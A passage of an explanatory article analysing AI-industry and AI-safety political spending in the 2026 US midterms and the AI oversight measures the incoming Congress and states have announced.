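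Leading the Future's largest spending in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, though NDTV Profit puts the figure at just over $4.1 million. Two Republican House candidates, in North Carolina and Montana, also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 supporting each of them. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races were defeated, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

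### What the results can't measure

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. If it backed 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning and eight with a 40% chance, it could expect 42 wins out of 48 even if its money had no effect. Leading the Future won 41, or 85%, so its spending may not have changed any election results. Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it was less effective, because it may have chosen harder races.

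The money given to safe candidates could still buy influence. A member of Congress who has accepted help may be readier to take a donor's call or agree to a small change in a bill. Because a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, a few such members can be enough to stop or weaken it, while supporters of a new law need allies at every stage. Equal influence over members would therefore help Leading the Future more than Public First.

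Donations don't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. The best measure of influence would be how these people vote on an AI bill, which they haven't done yet.

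The Democrats' national victory makes the general election results even harder to interpret. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the victory to anger over data centres, and Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But several Republicans Public First supported lost, while the Democrats it supported did better. Leading the Future's Republicans also lost close races, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had backed in the primary, held a contested seat in Florida. In these races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the candidate's sponsor did.

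Contests within one party avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. Bores lost and Fiefia won. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survived a primary in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres, after Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent over $1 million against him. These four races were chosen because they made the news, so we can't tell from them how voters usually treat a candidate's record on AI.

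Politicians' beliefs about why candidates won or lost may matter more than the actual reasons. If members of Congress think that AI money is now a liability, they will be more willing to vote against the industry, even if the economy or Trump's unpopularity decided their races. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, saying that members will fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. He wants that to be true, so his prediction needs checking against their votes.

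### What the new Congress has announced

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its members have made promises but haven't voted yet. Lau and colleagues describe the main promises, and the table adds what each would need.

| Announcement | Whose agreement it needs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of AI companies, Nvidia and the administration | A majority on a committee | Promised by Senate leader Chuck Schumer and others |
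| A special House panel on AI, or a joint committee with the Senate | A majority of the House, or of both chambers | Some incoming committee leaders oppose the House panel; Schumer hasn't taken a position on the joint one |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Nobody outside the group | Launched with more than two dozen House members from both parties |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | A House majority, 60 senators and the president | An outline, without full text |

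Investigations are the most likely to happen because Democrats can start them alone. A committee could compel a developer to hand over documents about safety incidents, which might give the public details that SB 53 lets companies keep confidential. But it couldn't order the developer to change anything. Senator Ed Markey has joked about planting new forests to print all the subpoenas. Democrats will have the power to issue those, but they would mostly need new laws to act on Representative Greg Casar's call to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

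The dispute over a special panel shows how support for an issue can conflict with its supporters' own interests. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled the panel out. The incoming chairs who oppose it are protecting their committees' control over AI bills, and they may be as willing as others to regulate the companies.

The new caucus has no formal power, but it could still be useful for safety. It plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond, so some members would have a proposal ready after the next serious incident. It also gives Republicans who favour safety rules a place to work with Democrats.

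The revised FRONTIER Act is the most important measure for frontier developers. It would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Even if all 56 Democratic senators backed it, the bill would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take many more Republican votes.

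States face fewer obstacles. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. The Cato Institute expects more AI bills in the states if Congress stalls. But Newsom and Hochul were also Democrats with Democratic legislatures, and both refused the strictest version they were offered. A new Democratic majority removes one source of opposition, but it doesn't make the governor willing to stop the release of a model.
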